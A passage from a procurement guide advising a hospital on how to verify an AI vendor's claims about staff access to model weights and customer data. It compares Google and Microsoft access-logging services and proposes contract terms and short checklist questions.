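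Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers of its Microsoft 365 office software decide whether a Microsoft engineer can see their data. An engineer who needs to see a customer's mailbox files a request, a Microsoft manager approves it, and then the customer accepts or refuses. A similar service for Microsoft's Azure cloud covers OpenAI models, among other services.

| | Google Access Transparency | Microsoft 365 Customer Lockbox | Azure Customer Lockbox |
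|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's part | Reads the log afterwards; a companion product lets the customer approve access first | Approves or refuses each request | Approves or refuses each request |
| If nobody replies | The log needs no reply | The request expires after 12 hours | The request expires after four days |
| Length of access | The logs record each action, with a reason | Four hours at most | The period stated in the request |
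| Main exceptions | Legal bans on telling the customer; access not aimed at customer data; standard automated systems | Government demands for data | Emergencies; accidental exposure; legal demands |

Microsoft can skip the customer's approval on Azure during a major outage or a security investigation, when its engineers may be most likely to need customers' data. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* explains that its access logs omit Google's standard automated systems because Google has reviewed their code. The gap is larger on Google's platform for building AI agents, where staff access to customers' data "isn't always logged", according to Google Cloud's *Supported services*.

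All three services cover customers' data, not the provider's own secrets. If the hospital pays to have a model adjusted on its own letters, it should ask whether the provider treats the adjusted weights as customer data, because the logs might then include them.

These products also weaken the argument that nobody could show outsiders a record of staff access. Without naming anybody, an AI developer could publish a monthly table of how many times its staff opened the weights of each released model, listing the job category and reason each time. No major developer appears to offer such a table.

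### When the vendor says that details help attackers

Larkfield may refuse to answer the checklist, arguing that the answers would help a thief, and for some details it would be right. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of members to choose whom to recruit, and an attacker could use a list of exceptions to choose which systems to attack first. An insider who knew the threshold at which monitoring software raises an alarm would know how much to copy each day without setting it off.

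Most items on the checklist don't require this kind of information. An attacker gains very little from learning that Larkfield removes access within one business day, or that its headcount includes contractors. A range is enough for the size of the group.

Larkfield could show more sensitive evidence in a confidential review, under an agreement that limits what the hospital may keep or repeat. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) similarly requires companies that provide it with online services to share summaries of tests in which outsiders tried to break in, and lets OpenAI or its auditor inspect relevant records and buildings under confidentiality obligations.

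Larkfield can fairly object that a confidential review for each of its thousands of customers would spread its security details widely. A hospital may also protect the documents less well than Larkfield does. One independent assessor who reports to all the customers is therefore better than separate reviews. The assessor sees the names and the exceptions and gives customers only the findings. METR's team inside Anthropic works on a similar principle, though it assesses risks from AI models rather than promises to customers.

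The vendor usually pays the assessor and agrees on the questions with them, which gives the vendor some influence over the answers. Customers can limit this influence by asking for a fixed set of questions, the size of each sample and the number of exceptions, and whether the vendor removed anything from the report.

### What to put in the contract

Standard contracts give customers few ways to check any of this. Those terms mostly concern customers' data. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) applies to its processing of customer data, and so do OpenAI's equivalents, OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum*. OpenAI gives its customers much weaker rights than it demands from its subcontractors:

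| | OpenAI's standard terms for customers | OpenAI's terms for subcontractors |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | At most once a year; OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead, where the law allows | OpenAI or its auditor may review documents, evidence and buildings during the contract and for a year afterwards |
| Incidents | Notice of a personal data breach without undue delay | Notice of any security incident within 24 hours |
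| Changes | Notice of new companies that process customer data, possibly by blog post | Notice before any material change that could weaken protection of confidential data |

The difference reflects bargaining power as well as need, because a supplier may have only one customer like OpenAI, while the hospital is one of OpenAI's many similar customers.

A buyer with enough money at stake can negotiate. *Pre-Contract Due Diligence And Operational Safeguards For AI Vendor Engagements* (Sircar, 2026), a lawyer's guide for companies buying AI, advises turning each weakness found during the checks into a contract term. For example, if Larkfield admits that it sometimes removes access late, the contract can set a deadline for removing it.

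Four rights would help most with a claim about staff access:

- An audit right that covers the checklist. It should name the weights and the training code, because a clause about "systems that process customer data" would probably leave out the recipe.
- Notice of incidents and changes. The hospital should hear within a fixed time if someone steals the weights of a model it uses, even if the thief never touched its letters. It should also hear if the restricted group outgrows the promised range or the weights move to another cloud company.
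- A review by a third party that both sides accept. The contract should settle who pays, which statements the assessor tests and what the assessor may tell the hospital.
- Supervised viewing of logs. Larkfield's administrator shares the screen and replaces names with fixed code numbers, and the hospital chooses which entries to look at.

The contract also needs a consequence for false statements, such as a right to leave without penalty. Otherwise, the hospital could discover that the group has 900 members and still have to pay for two more years.

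Subcontractors are harder to cover. Sircar warns that a customer may not be able to inspect them directly and suggests making the vendor responsible for what they do. If Larkfield keeps its weights on another company's servers, the hospital is unlikely to get the right to audit that company's technicians, but Larkfield could still accept liability for their actions.

### What a small buyer can get

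A hospital that spends a few thousand dollars a year probably can't get any of the four rights. It can usually get the vendor's audit reports or a summary, notice of new subcontractors that handle its data, and replies to a short list of questions. It may also be able to see when the vendor's staff access its data, though this can cost extra. Microsoft, for example, offers Customer Lockbox only in its E5 plans or as an add-on.

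The list of questions should be short, because a salesperson is more likely to get three answers from the security team than thirty. These three would be a good choice:

1. How many people can open the weights of the model we use, to the nearest range, and does that include contractors, administrators and AI agents?
2. Do people finish their training before they get access or afterwards?
3. Would you tell us if someone stole those weights?

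The hospital should ask for written answers and try to attach them to the contract. Even if the vendor refuses to attach them, it is easier to hold a company to a specific written statement than to a phrase like "small group".

Small buyers can do more together. Hospitals often buy supplies through purchasing groups, which could commission one assessment for all their members. The groups could also press the vendor to include statements about its restricted group among the controls in its SOC 2 report, so that an accountant tests them once on behalf of all customers. This would cost the vendor little if the statements are already true.

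If a vendor refuses to answer, the hospital should compare it with other vendors as if it had never made the claim. The refusal doesn't show that the claim is false, since the vendor may have a policy of refusing everyone.
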